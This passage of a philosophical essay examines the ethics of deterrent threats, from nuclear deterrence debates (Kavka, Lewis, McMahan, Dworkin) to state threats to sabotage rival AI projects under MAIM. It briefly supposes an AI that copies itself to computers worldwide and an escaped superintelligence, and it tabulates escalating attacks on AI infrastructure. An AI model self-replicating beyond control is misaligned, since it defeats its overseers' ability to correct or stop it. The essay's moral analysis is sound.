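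Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from an example adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would both do better if they harvested together, but one farmer's crops ripen first, and he will move to Florida once the harvest is in. His neighbor will help him only if he sincerely promises to help in return. Keeping the promise means extra work for him, but he has a reason to keep it because he still does better than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. Carrying out a failed threat has no such justification. In the numerical example, it leaves the country with a loss of 120, which is worse than any possible outcome of making no threat. On this later view, the innkeeper has no reason to kill the brother.

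### Whether real deterrence is paradoxical

Lewis accepts Kavka's first conclusion but thinks it has nothing to do with actual nuclear weapons. He compares the puzzle to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for yours. A Christian who is asked whether accepting would make you a hero or a damned soul should answer that the case is bogus, because the Devil has no power to trade in souls. Lewis thinks it is just as bogus to imagine an American president who knows that nothing is left but revenge.

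After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country would survive or what the enemy would do next. A counterattack might destroy the missiles still in the enemy's silos, or persuade the enemy to stop. It might also provoke another attack and kill vast numbers of people for nothing. Lewis thinks a counterattack could still be the best gamble available. If American officers intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it would be right, their intention is not wrong. He thinks this intention would be more than enough to deter the Soviet Union, since even the most careful strike on its missiles would do dreadful damage.

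One could object that the Pentagon had plans for all-out attacks. Lewis agrees that an all-out salvo could never be right, but he doubts that anyone intended to launch one, because military planners prepare many options that nobody expects to use. He says anyone who did intend it was wrong to form that intention, since a smaller threat would have deterred the enemy just as well.

Lewis is persuasive about how little the president would know. But ignorance is a weak reason for a counterattack, because the deaths would be close to certain and the benefits would be a guess. Lewis himself describes most of the people it would kill as the enemy's victims. His argument also does not remove the philosophical problem. The innkeeper knows that killing the brother would achieve nothing, so he is in the situation that Lewis thinks a president could never be in. Lewis has to agree with Kavka that the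 innkeeper may form the intention if nothing else will work but must not carry it out.

### Whether the wrong lies in the intention or the risk

McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence, but he thinks the argument from intention gives the wrong reason for opposing it. He asks the argument's supporters whether the ban on intending to use nuclear weapons is absolute. If it isn't, a defender of deterrence can treat the intention as the lesser evil. Kenny, who rejects this defense, says it would make the intention look like "a slight and almost metaphysical evil" next to the good of keeping the peace.

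McMahan argues that if the ban is absolute, running a successful deterrent is as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, which he considers absurd. He notes that even supporters of the argument are reluctant to accept this conclusion. The American Catholic bishops, for instance, condemned the intention to kill innocent people but did not call for immediate disarmament.

A strict moralist could challenge this part of McMahan's case by holding that lying and murder are both always forbidden but that murder is much worse. McMahan assumes that if two duties never have exceptions, breaking one must be as wrong as breaking the other. He allows that one act can be more evil or have worse results than the other, but he insists that they are equally wrong in their intrinsic character, which his opponents would deny.

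McMahan's examples are stronger. Two imaginary countries, Sinceria and Incertia, face the same hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have heard the argument from intention, so they avoid deciding what they would do. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack them. McMahan gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and that its leaders would then retaliate 90 percent of the time. The chance that they use nuclear weapons is 0.9 percent. If Incertia has a 10 percent chance of being attacked and its leaders, under terrible pressure, would retaliate 40 percent of the time, their chance is 4 percent. The argument from intention implies that only Sinceria's leaders act wrongly, even though Incertia is over four times as likely to commit the massacre.

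McMahan concludes that the wrong lies in the risk of using the weapons. He argues that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that risks someone else's doing it in your name. A person can risk committing a deliberate act, as a man with an explosive temper does when he buys a gun. This objection is not absolute, so the size of the risk matters. If the innkeeper's threat lowers the chance of arson from 60 percent to 2 percent, and he would have an even chance of killing the brother after a fire, he is accepting a 1 percent risk of committing murder to make twelve deaths far less likely. McMahan's argument counts heavily against the threat but could still leave it permissible.

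Thomson and Scanlon, who think that intentions rarely settle whether an act is permissible, would also judge the innkeeper's threat by whom it frightens, whom it protects and how likely it is to end in murder. His intention would matter as evidence of what he will do later, which Scanlon calls its predictive significance. A defender of the wrongful intentions principle can object that Thomson and Scanlon mostly discuss the intention with which someone acts now. Planning to murder somebody next week is a separate choice, and it may be wrong even if dropping a bomb for a bad reason is no worse than dropping it for a good one.

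*Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) uses imaginary missile defenses to argue that intention matters. One device deflects half of the enemy's missiles to enemy cities that its owner has chosen. Another returns half of them to wherever the enemy launched them. If many launch sites are near cities, the two devices may protect their owners equally well and kill as many civilians. They would be morally alike if only risk mattered, but the first owner has picked out civilians to kill, while the second has only failed to spare them. In Dworkin's simpler example, if someone throws a grenade into your house, you may throw it back at him, but it is doubtful that you may throw it into his neighbor's house.

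Dworkin thinks it wrong both to use nuclear weapons and to threaten to use them. He holds that an intention shows how other people's interests enter into our reasoning. The innkeeper who plans to kill the brother treats the brother's life as something to bargain with. That is an objection to the threat even if the risk is small, so both intention and risk can count when we judge a threat.

### Quinn and the right to threaten

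Warren Quinn, in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), argues that the right to protect ourselves includes a right to make threats, and that the right to punish comes from the right to threaten. Most people would say the reverse, that a government may threaten burglars with prison because it may imprison them. Quinn asks us to imagine a machine that would automatically punish anyone who attacked us. If we may switch it on to protect ourselves, he thinks, we may also punish attackers ourselves when we have no machine.

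Like Gauthier, Quinn argues from the right to make a threat to the right to carry it out, but he starts from rights instead of the agent's interests, and this limits what he can justify. My right to protect myself against a burglar gives me no right to threaten the burglar's daughter. Nor may the innkeeper threaten the brother. He may threaten the arsonist with prison, or perhaps something worse, and if he has the right to make the threat, he may carry it out. By the same reasoning, a government may threaten the leaders who order a nuclear attack, but not the people of their cities.

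Daniel Farrell takes a similar view in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*. He starts from the principle that when someone's own wrongful conduct forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed, the victim may defend himself by making the wrongdoer bear the harm. Farrell argues that this principle also justifies some violence meant to deter. But it again covers only the wrongdoer, so it applies to the arsonist and not to the brother, who forces no such choice on the innkeeper.

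Even retaliation against a wrongdoer may be wrong if its only purpose is to deter others. Quinn thinks such punishment uses the wrongdoer as a means. In *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, Otsuka (1996) disagrees, arguing that an individual's right of self-protection can justify such punishment. If Quinn is right, the innkeeper may not punish the arsonist after the fire merely to make other arsonists believe his next threat.

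In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Claire Finkelstein holds that a commander may threaten a disproportionate response to deter an enemy, although he would normally have no right to carry it out. Many people would agree, perhaps because they picture the enemy backing down. The example challenges Quinn's link between threats and acts, which implies that the commander has no right to make the threat unless he also has a right to carry it out.

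### Bluffing

The innkeeper could threaten to kill the brother without meaning it. That would be a lie, but lying to an arsonist is only a minor wrong when it saves twelve people, and McMahan says it would be absurd to object to a nuclear bluff for being deceitful. Bluffing doesn't violate the wrongful intentions principle either, since a bluffer doesn't intend to carry out the threat.

Bluffing is harder for a government, because nuclear weapons need crews. McMahan argues that if everyone from the president down were bluffing, the enemy would soon find out. The armed forces therefore choose people who will fire on command and train them to do it, and these crews must intend to fire even if the president privately does not. Politicians in a democracy also cannot run for office on a promise to bluff, so voters who support deterrence are authorizing a real intention to fire.

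McMahan tests this with a head of state who is certain that he would never use nuclear weapons. Only he can order their release, he can keep his secret, and his country will probably suffer a nuclear attack if it does not appear to have a deterrent. McMahan thinks this leader has a duty to bluff. But the officers below him intend to fire if he gives the order, so the policy is still wrong according to the argument from intention.

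A supporter of that argument might answer that the officers, not the bluffing leader, are responsible for what the officers intend. McMahan replies that voters could then demand a nuclear deterrent and claim that only their leaders are responsible for the intention to use it. Anyone who rejects that excuse from voters should also reject it from the bluffing leader.

The example works partly because McMahan makes it safe. Nobody but the leader can fire the weapons, and the leader's choice has no effect on what happens after he leaves office. A real leader who bluffs for years hands his successor a working arsenal and crews who don't know he was bluffing. The innkeeper faces a smaller version of this problem if he needs help. If he asks his son to wait outside the brother's house with a rifle, the threat will look convincing because the son means it, but the innkeeper can no longer be sure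 that nobody will shoot.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Another possibility is to own the weapons and say nothing definite about using them. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought the mere existence of the superpowers' arsenals, together with everyone's ignorance about how a war would go, kept both sides cautious. He called this "existential deterrence". Lewis agrees, and adds that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons easily looks frightening. The innkeeper could similarly buy a rifle, let the arsonist see it, and refuse to discuss the brother.

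Ambiguity is a separate option only if the innkeeper has not made up his mind. If he has secretly decided to shoot, he is hiding a wrongful intention, and if he has secretly decided not to, he is bluffing without words. Dworkin calls the national version "mere possession", in which a country makes clear that it has no plans either way. He thinks such a country is less likely to use the weapons than one that firmly intends to, but more likely than one that is bluffing. He therefore ranks mere possession above ordinary deterrence, at least for someone who judges policies by their results.

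Dworkin acknowledges that his ranking leaves out the policy's effect on the enemy, which is what made Incertia more dangerous than Sinceria. An undecided government is less likely to retaliate after an attack but may be more likely to suffer one. Which of these matters more is a factual question about how easy the enemy is to deter. Ambiguity is safer than a firm threat if Lewis is right that deterrence is easy, but the firm threat may be safer if hesitation encourages the enemy to attack.

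Ramsey at first hoped that an enemy's uncertainty about American intentions could help deter it, but he later came to doubt that a government could keep up such ambiguity without meaning the threat. An army has to train for something, and its crews need to know what their orders might be. Dupuy (2021) argues in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* that existential deterrence is the only form of nuclear deterrence that is even somewhat rational, and that it is still an ethical abomination. His argument relies on an unusual theory of time, on which nothing could happen except what does happen. Someone who rejects that theory can still worry that leaders who refuse to decide in peacetime whether they would carry out a threat will have to decide during a crisis.

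### Automatic retaliation

A defender who cannot trust himself to retaliate can have someone or something else do it. Kavka mentions people known to be vengeful, machines, and the defender's future self after he has corrupted himself. The strategist Herman Kahn had imagined the extreme version, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy the earth if nuclear weapons exploded over the United States.

In *The Doomsday Machine*, Lawrence Alexander (1980) uses the name for a slightly gentler device, a satellite that detects every crime and can determine whether the criminal knew he was doing wrong and had no excuse. If so, it disintegrates him, even for deliberately parking too long. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once a crime has occurred. Most people think it was excessive to hang pickpockets, so the satellite ought to seem excessive to them too.

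Alexander then describes a burglar with a weak heart who phones a man to say that he will search the man's house that night. He asks the man to leave his valuables in plain sight so that the search does not kill the burglar. The man hides them on a high shelf and comes home to find the burglar dead. Another thief warns the owner of a castle that he intends to cross the moat and cannot swim. Few people think the owner has to drain the moat. Alexander sees no relevant difference between the moat and the satellite, since in both cases someone knowingly risks his life to do something he has no right to do.

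Alexander considers several differences between the satellite and the moat that might matter. The satellite never fails, but a moat that drowned only one thief in three would be no more objectionable. The satellite kills after the crime, but so would a guard snake whose venom took a year to work. The moat keeps the thief out, while killing a criminal afterward doesn't undo his crime. He answers this last point with the example of a diamond that carries a clear warning and explodes if anyone tries to steal it. The explosion doesn't save the diamond, but he thinks the thief still has no valid complaint.

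Alexander concludes that a harm meant to prevent wrongdoing may exceed what the wrongdoer deserves if two conditions hold. The wrongdoer must have no right to do what triggers the harm (the wrongful act principle) and must have had adequate notice of the harm (the notice principle). Alexander applies these principles even to 500 sunbathers trespassing on a courthouse lawn. He says the sheriff may set up a machine gun to start firing in five minutes, warn them and leave, even though the sheriff could have carried them off by hand.

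Many readers will think the machine gun example refutes Alexander's view. Alexander quotes the philosopher Alan Goldman's objection that a warning does not make an injustice just. If I warn you that I will assault you whenever you say something I think is false, you can avoid the assault by keeping quiet, but I still have no right to assault you. Alexander's wrongful act principle rules out that assault, because you have a right to speak. But it does not protect the sunbather who stays on the lawn out of stubbornness, because he has no right to be there, and his trespassing hardly gives the sheriff a right to kill him.

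Alexander is unsure whether a person may do what the machine may do. Suppose the castle's owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking the thief in the moat, and he can call them off with a whistle. If he must blow it, a machine that nobody can stop would let him avoid a duty he would otherwise have. Alexander says this would give us an incentive to build such machines. It could equally be a reason to distrust them, because a man who throws away the whistle in advance has made sure he cannot do what he ought to do.

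Dworkin notes that a machine that retaliates automatically deters attacks better, because the enemy cannot hope for mercy, but that it removes the chance to change one's mind if an attack comes. Douglas Lackey, a philosopher who opposed nuclear deterrence, had argued that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to build a device that will force you to do it, provided there is a real chance that the occasion will arise. Dworkin replies that this assumes without argument that Kavka is mistaken in accepting a small risk of doing wrong to prevent a catastrophe, and that a machine merely fixes the size of that risk. A machine also adds the risk of retaliating against a false alarm that a person might have recognized in time.

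Even if Alexander's argument justifies the satellite, it does not justify killing most of the people who would die in nuclear retaliation. The satellite destroys only the pickpocket. Most of the people in Moscow would have had no part in ordering an attack, so the wrongful act principle would not allow a machine to kill them for it. Similarly, the innkeeper could wire the house of the arsonist's brother to explode if the inn burned, and warn both brothers. He would still have arranged the murder of a man who did nothing to trigger the bomb.

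## How far the nuclear arguments carry over to sabotage

Killing the arsonist's brother would be pointless as well as wrong, because the inn would already have burned. Suppose the innkeeper instead threatens to break into the arsonist's shed and pour away any kerosene he sees the arsonist buy. If the arsonist buys some anyway, the threat has failed, but pouring the kerosene away may still save the lodgers. The innkeeper can carry out this threat because he wants to save them, without having to become vengeful.

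Most threats to sabotage AI projects resemble the threat to pour away the kerosene, so they avoid part of the moral problem with nuclear threats. For the same reason, they lack a common excuse for nuclear threats, that nobody expects to carry them out.

### What the act can still achieve

Walzer thinks threatening massive nuclear retaliation may serve a rational purpose but carrying it out could not. He quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who said that even after a nuclear attack had killed and injured millions of Americans, he would not want to strike the attacker's cities. Walzer calls this humane but adds that people who agree should probably say so quietly, because deterrence depends on the enemy not hearing them. A general in charge of cyber operations would have no such reluctance to hide, because he would want to disrupt a rival's project that was about to produce an AI nobody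 could stop, even if his government had never threatened to.

Kavka's paradoxes arise only if the party making the threat will have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. A government that could still prevent a catastrophe by permissible sabotage has no such reasons, so it can sincerely intend the sabotage without corrupting itself. But this means that defenders of threatened sabotage mostly have to show that the sabotage itself would be permissible, whereas defenders of nuclear deterrence could defend the threat while conceding that destroying Moscow would be monstrous.

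Dworkin points out that there are four possible positions on nuclear weapons, because using them and threatening to use them may each be permissible or not. Most of the nuclear debate concerned whether the threat could be permissible if the use was wrong. With sabotage, it could also be wrong to threaten a permissible operation, because announcing it could do harm that the operation itself would not.

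Sabotage has this advantage over retaliation only while there is still something to prevent. If an AI has already copied itself to computers around the world, destroying the data center that produced it is revenge. The same is true if the rival has already gained the dominance the saboteur feared and cannot be made to give it up. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to prevent the attack. A saboteur who waits for better evidence may therefore end up in the position Kennan imagined for himself, able to do harm but no longer able to do good.

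### Whether the threat takes hostages

In the 1980s, the philosopher Steven Lee described nuclear deterrence as a form of hostage-holding. Each superpower put the other's citizens at risk without their consent to control what their government did. A bank robber who holds a gun to a teller's head wrongs her even if the police do as he says and he lets her go.

Ramsey's example of babies tied to car bumpers was meant to show the same wrong, but Walzer thinks the comparison is poor. He says the babies are more like the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs. Those civilians were prisoners, whereas Americans and Russians under nuclear deterrence were "hostages who lead normal lives", and most of them seldom thought about it. McMahan replies that deterrence does have present victims, including people psychologically damaged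 by fear and people made poorer by spending on weapons. Walzer knew of no evidence for the psychological harm.

Even so, Walzer condemns the threat. He imagines a state that prevents murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. The policy would be repugnant even if it worked so well that the police never killed anyone.

A government that threatens to corrupt a rival's training run puts pressure on the people who decide whether the run goes ahead, and they stand to lose the run itself. They are much like a driver who learns that the city will tow his car if he leaves it in front of the fire station. If a threat of sabotage involved nothing more than this, Lee's objection would not apply to it, because computers cannot be hostages.

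Such a mild threat may not deter anyone. Kenny asked whether any use of nuclear weapons was both ethically justified and extensive enough to support the deterrent threat, and the same question applies to sabotage. In a 2025 critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a government that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because both lose the project. So the government might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

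Suppose a government values a finished superintelligence at 100, and the project costs 10. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, carrying on is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, while halting is worth nothing. The government will carry on unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. The saboteur could instead threaten a punishment that would leave the rival worse off by more than 30. But little is left to threaten inside the project, so the punishment has to fall on something else, and the most effective targets tend to be things ordinary people depend on.

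A government can hold people hostage with a threat that isn't aimed at them. Ramsey once argued that the United States could deter a nuclear attack by targeting only military forces, because strikes on them would kill so many civilians nearby. Walzer objected that a strategist who relies on those deaths is responsible for them, even if he calls them collateral. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, also wants American nuclear weapons aimed at an adversary's military power and senior leaders instead of its population. Walzer's objection applies to that policy if it still depends on the fear of civilian deaths, but not if the leaders would be deterred by the threat to their forces and their own lives alone.

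One way to test whether a sabotage threat uses civilians as hostages is to ask how the officials making it would react if the rival offered to move every hospital's records out of the buildings where it trains AI. Officials who welcome the offer want to stop the project, while any who are disappointed, because blowing up an isolated building would frighten the rival less, have been using the patients as hostages. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably pass this test, since they want data centers far from cities and hope that inspections would spare the ones that only serve customers.

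### Forbidding research

A government deterred by nuclear threats gives up very little, because it had no right to destroy its rival's cities anyway. A government threatened with sabotage would have to stop research that is legal in its own country and might cure diseases. Even if the demand to stop is justified, it takes something away from people who have so far acted within their rights.

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that countries currently regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Under nuclear deterrence, the established nuclear powers could build and keep their weapons, and the red line was launching them. They note an exception for countries other than the five official nuclear powers, for which building the weapons is itself the red line. That rule comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every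 country has joined.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They say that mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation, while MAIM is "preemption", like the American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. "Prevention" would be more accurate, since neither danger has to be imminent. The comparison is otherwise a good one, but it helps their case less than it might seem to. Iran had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but no government has made a similar promise not to automate AI research.

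Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because the country seeking total dominance is the one behaving unilaterally and coercively. In their view, pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. The threat could be unilateral and coercive and still be self-defense. If a man hears his neighbor beating a child and shouts that he will break down the door unless it stops, he is acting unilaterally and coercively, but he is right to do it if the neighbor really is beating a child. Similarly, the case for threatening sabotage depends on whether the rival project really is a bid for dominance. Calling it one does not settle the question, and the evidence that either superpower intends to dominate the other is still thin.

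Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but a prediction that people will come to accept sabotage is not a reason to think it acceptable. Until they do accept it, the people it would harm do not know the risk they have taken on. Dworkin's essay opens with a quoted passage that describes terrorists as attacking people who "do not understand themselves to be at war" and who think of themselves as civilians. Engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco also think of themselves as civilians. If governments are going to treat their work as an act of war, they should warn them early enough for them to change jobs.

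### Weapons that stay unused and weapons that do not

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Walzer thinks this is much of the reason people put up with nuclear deterrence. The strategy is horrifying but has been bloodless. He doubts that anyone would have accepted it for long if governments had needed to kill millions of people from time to time to prove they were serious.

Sabotage differs from nuclear weapons because its supporters expect governments to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be worthwhile even against a rival that nobody could deter, because repeated interference would slow the project, make the rival spend money on protection and show that other countries were increasingly alarmed. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between rivals are already normal. A government might disrupt foreign AI projects several times a year while describing the program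 as deterrence.

The government then has to justify each operation as an act rather than a threat, and small risks add up. Suppose it carries out four operations a year for five years, and each has a 5 percent chance of seriously harming bystanders. The chance that at least one of the 20 harms them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Kavka's defense of wrongful intentions assumes at most a small risk of having to act on them, so it cannot justify a program in which the government is nearly certain to carry out some of its threats.

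Sabotage meant to send a message, which Hendrycks and Khoja accept as a last resort, is especially hard to justify because a diplomat can deliver a message without damaging anything. It may be justified if it also stops dangerous work. Otherwise, the government is destroying other people's property only to show that it is upset.

Routine sabotage can also stop being deterrence. A threat deters only if its target can avoid the harm by complying. A company that suffers sabotage whether or not it automates its research gains no protection by holding back. Walzer noticed a similar danger in the plans for limited nuclear war that strategists drew up around 1960. They wanted threats that were morally acceptable and therefore believable. He thought that if they succeeded, governments would be tempted to forget about deterrence and start the destruction whenever it suited them. Sabotage is easier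 to justify than nuclear war, so the temptation to use it will be stronger.

Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Each superpower could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither could expect to strike first with impunity, and both could wait. Under MAIM, each side plans to strike first and watches the other for a sign that it should act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had warned that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr wants the two governments to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

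Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics who compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence are using the wrong standard. They say MAIM does not need retaliation, because a state disrupts a project it considers an imminent threat without waiting for an attack. They also say it does not need attribution (the victim's ability to tell who was responsible), because the fear of sabotage can deter no matter who carries it out. This is mostly right as an account of how a threat might work, but it weakens the moral case for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence has two features in its favor: the weapons stay in their silos, and nobody fires them until someone else has done something terrible. A policy of striking first without being identified has neither, and if the victim guesses wrong about who did it, an uninvolved country may suffer the response.

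Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, so that no single step would give one country control of the rest. If so, the fear of domination justifies much less force than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose. But AI has progressed fast enough since he wrote in early 2026 that a government could reasonably refuse to stake its independence on this forecast. Gradual, uneven progress would also do little to remove the danger of losing control of an AI, which he acknowledges as a separate risk.

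### Where the nuclear problem returns

Threats of sabotage become harder to tell apart from the nuclear threats that troubled Walzer as they move up the escalation ladder. Delaney's list of possible attacks on AI projects goes further than the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues drew. The list includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

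| Threatened step | Would it stop the project? | Who else would it put at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the project's files | For a while, if there is no clean copy | Few people, if the code cannot spread |
| Blacking out the public power grid | Perhaps not, because data centers have generators | Everyone who depends on the grid |
| Missile strikes on data centers | Probably for longer, if enough of them hit | Workers, customers and, if war follows, both populations |
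| Attacks on assets unrelated to AI | Only if the rival government gives in | Usually the people who rely on those assets |
| A high-altitude nuclear explosion | Probably for years | The whole country |

A high-altitude nuclear explosion would stop a rival's AI project, as sabotage is meant to, but it would also shut down water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals for hundreds of millions of people. Being useful is therefore not enough to make sabotage better than retaliation, just as it is not enough to justify bombing a city to kill one general.

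Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland with conventional weapons alone. If he is right, and a project is spread over that many sites, a government that threatens to stop it by force is either bluffing or making a nuclear threat.

Strikes on a nuclear-armed country also raise the puzzle about pointless retaliation again, this time for the victim. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Suppose China disabled an American project. Destroying a Chinese city in response would not restore the project, and it would invite the destruction of an American one. An American president would have the same reasons as Kennan not to do it. The saboteur is relying on the president to act on those reasons,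 and is risking cities in both countries if the president does not.

Walzer later came to think some preventive force is permissible if it stops short of war. His examples are the arms embargo and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq after 1991. International law counts such measures as acts of war, but he considers them much easier to justify than an invasion because they lack war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". He had in mind a brutal regime with a record of aggression or mass murder. Careful cyber sabotage might qualify as force short of war, but a missile strike on China or the United States would not, because the attacker could not know that it wouldn't lead to war.

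Threats against assets unrelated to AI most resemble the hostage-holding of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states could use them to deter a project "long before it goes online", when there is no data center yet to attack. Threatening a government asset, such as a naval base or a spy satellite, is a threat of punishment, but it is at least aimed at the people who made the decision. Threatening a port that feeds a city works by endangering people who have no say in the project. Unlike nuclear retaliation, carrying out such a threat might still achieve something, because the attacker could offer to stop as soon as the project did. That alone would not justify it, since a kidnapper who cuts off a hostage's finger to speed up the ransom may also achieve something.

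### When the rival crosses the line

Suppose a government has warned that it will disable any project that fully automates AI research, and a rival goes ahead anyway. The threat does not bind the government in the way a promise would, even though officials will feel bound by it. A promise gives the recipient a claim to have it kept, which the recipient can waive. The rival has no claim to be sabotaged, and would gladly waive such a claim if it had one.

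The government may have made promises to others. If Japan gave up its own AI project because the United States had promised to stop a dangerous Chinese one, the United States might owe it to Japan to carry out permissible sabotage that it would rather have avoided. But the promise could not make wrongful sabotage permissible, just as promising your brother that you will beat up a stranger does not give you the right to do it.

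If a rival had no right to take the dangerous step and knew from the warning that sabotage would follow, it has less ground for complaint than if it had been sabotaged without notice. The warning therefore makes permissible sabotage fairer, but it does not help justify sabotage that would hurt people who never received the warning or could not have acted on it.

Officials will then say that if they don't carry out the threat, nobody will believe them again. Political scientists disagree about how true this is. Daryl Press studied several crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and concluded that leaders judged an enemy's threats by its power and interests at the time, not by whether it had backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo later found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings"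 without acting on them, and that the United States might therefore take a real one for a bluff. So credibility probably matters somewhat, but nobody can say how much a particular act of sabotage would add to it.

Covert sabotage does little to show resolve, because the countries it is meant to deter do not know who did it. A government cannot defend an operation as a show of resolve and also plan to deny it. Open sabotage can backfire if it delays the project by only, say, three weeks, because every other country then sees that the threat was weak.

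The need to keep threats credible can reasonably decide whether to carry one out if the harm falls only on people who are liable to it. Suppose officials may permissibly corrupt a reckless project's files but are unsure that it is worth the trouble. They may count the deterrent effect on the next developer as a reason to go ahead, but they may not kill a night guard to achieve it. Even Gauthier eventually stopped defending carrying out threats that had failed to deter.

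The government also has to decide again because the facts will have changed. Suppose it made its threat two years ago, when it could have shut down the rival's only large data center through a flaw in the cooling software. Since then the developer has fixed the flaw, copied its model to six other sites and started handling a region's emergency calls in the original building. Only missiles would work now, and they might not work for long. The sabotage that the government threatened was permissible, but it is no longer possible, and a missile strike is a different act.

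New alternatives can appear as well. In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared to strike, then accepted a Russian-brokered deal under which Syria handed over about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons. Critics have said ever since that he damaged American credibility. Syria had not given up everything, and it used sarin again in 2017. Still, the deal removed far more of the weapons than the planned strikes would have, and Syria had not agreed to such a deal when Obama drew the line.

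Sometimes it is better not to attack a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. China has not used a nuclear weapon in war in the six decades since. The advisers could not have known that, and an escaped superintelligence might do harm much sooner. But officials who had publicly sworn to prevent a Chinese bomb would have found it much harder to decide against attacking.

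A government that threatens sabotage can openly state the kind of moral limit that Lewis attached to nuclear retaliation. It can say that it will disable a rival's project if the rival automates its AI research, but only if this can be done without killing people or starting a war. A rival that believes this knows that the threat endangers its computers but not its citizens. The government should also let people who had no part in making the threat decide whether to carry it out, since those who made it will be tempted to prove that they meant it.

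## Accepting the threat for a limited time

Interim acceptance is the view that a state may keep a morally troubling deterrent for a limited time, on strict conditions, while working to make it unnecessary. A government may be unable to show that its threat is right and still have good reason to fear dropping it immediately. A doctor faces a similar problem with a patient who has taken a strong sedative for years. The drug is harming her, but stopping suddenly could cause fatal seizures, so a good doctor keeps prescribing it in smaller and smaller doses. Continuing the prescription is justified only if the doses actually shrink.

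The Catholic Church accepted nuclear deterrence on these terms in the early 1980s and withdrew its acceptance several decades later. Its documents show what can happen to such conditions over time.

### What the Church accepted

In 1979 Cardinal John Krol spoke for the American bishops in support of SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, the bishops were willing to tolerate the weapons as the lesser of two evils while negotiations moved toward phasing out deterrence. If the hope of phasing it out disappeared, the Church's attitude would "almost certainly have to shift to one of uncompromising condemnation".

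Three years later, Pope John Paul II (1982) took a similar position in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, written for a United Nations session on disarmament. He wrote that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", though only as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament" and not as an end in itself. He also warned that each side tends to want a small margin of safety over the other, so a search for balance easily becomes a search for superiority.

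The American bishops turned this sentence into a set of conditions. They adopted the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference (1983). In it they gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance":

- Nuclear deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Plans to fight a long nuclear war, or to "prevail" in one, are unacceptable.
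- A country may have enough weapons to deter an attack, but it must not seek superiority.
- Deterrence must be a step toward progressive disarmament, and the government should judge each new weapon or doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

The bishops used these conditions to judge actual policies. They opposed missiles that could quickly destroy the enemy's missiles but were easy to destroy, because such weapons are useful mainly for striking first. They supported a verifiable halt to new nuclear weapons, deep cuts on both sides and a ban on nuclear tests. They told Catholics that these judgments depended on disputed facts and did not bind their consciences the way the underlying moral principles did.

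### Keeping weapons one may not use

The bishops condemned any attack on a city, even in retaliation after the enemy had destroyed American cities. They also held that nobody may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence. These positions raise the question of what purpose they thought the missiles served.

The U.S. Catholic bishops avoided an outright contradiction by not condemning every possible use of nuclear weapons. They ruled out attacking cities and starting a nuclear war but were only "highly skeptical" about limited retaliation against military targets. This left the government something it might permissibly intend. American officials had also assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such.

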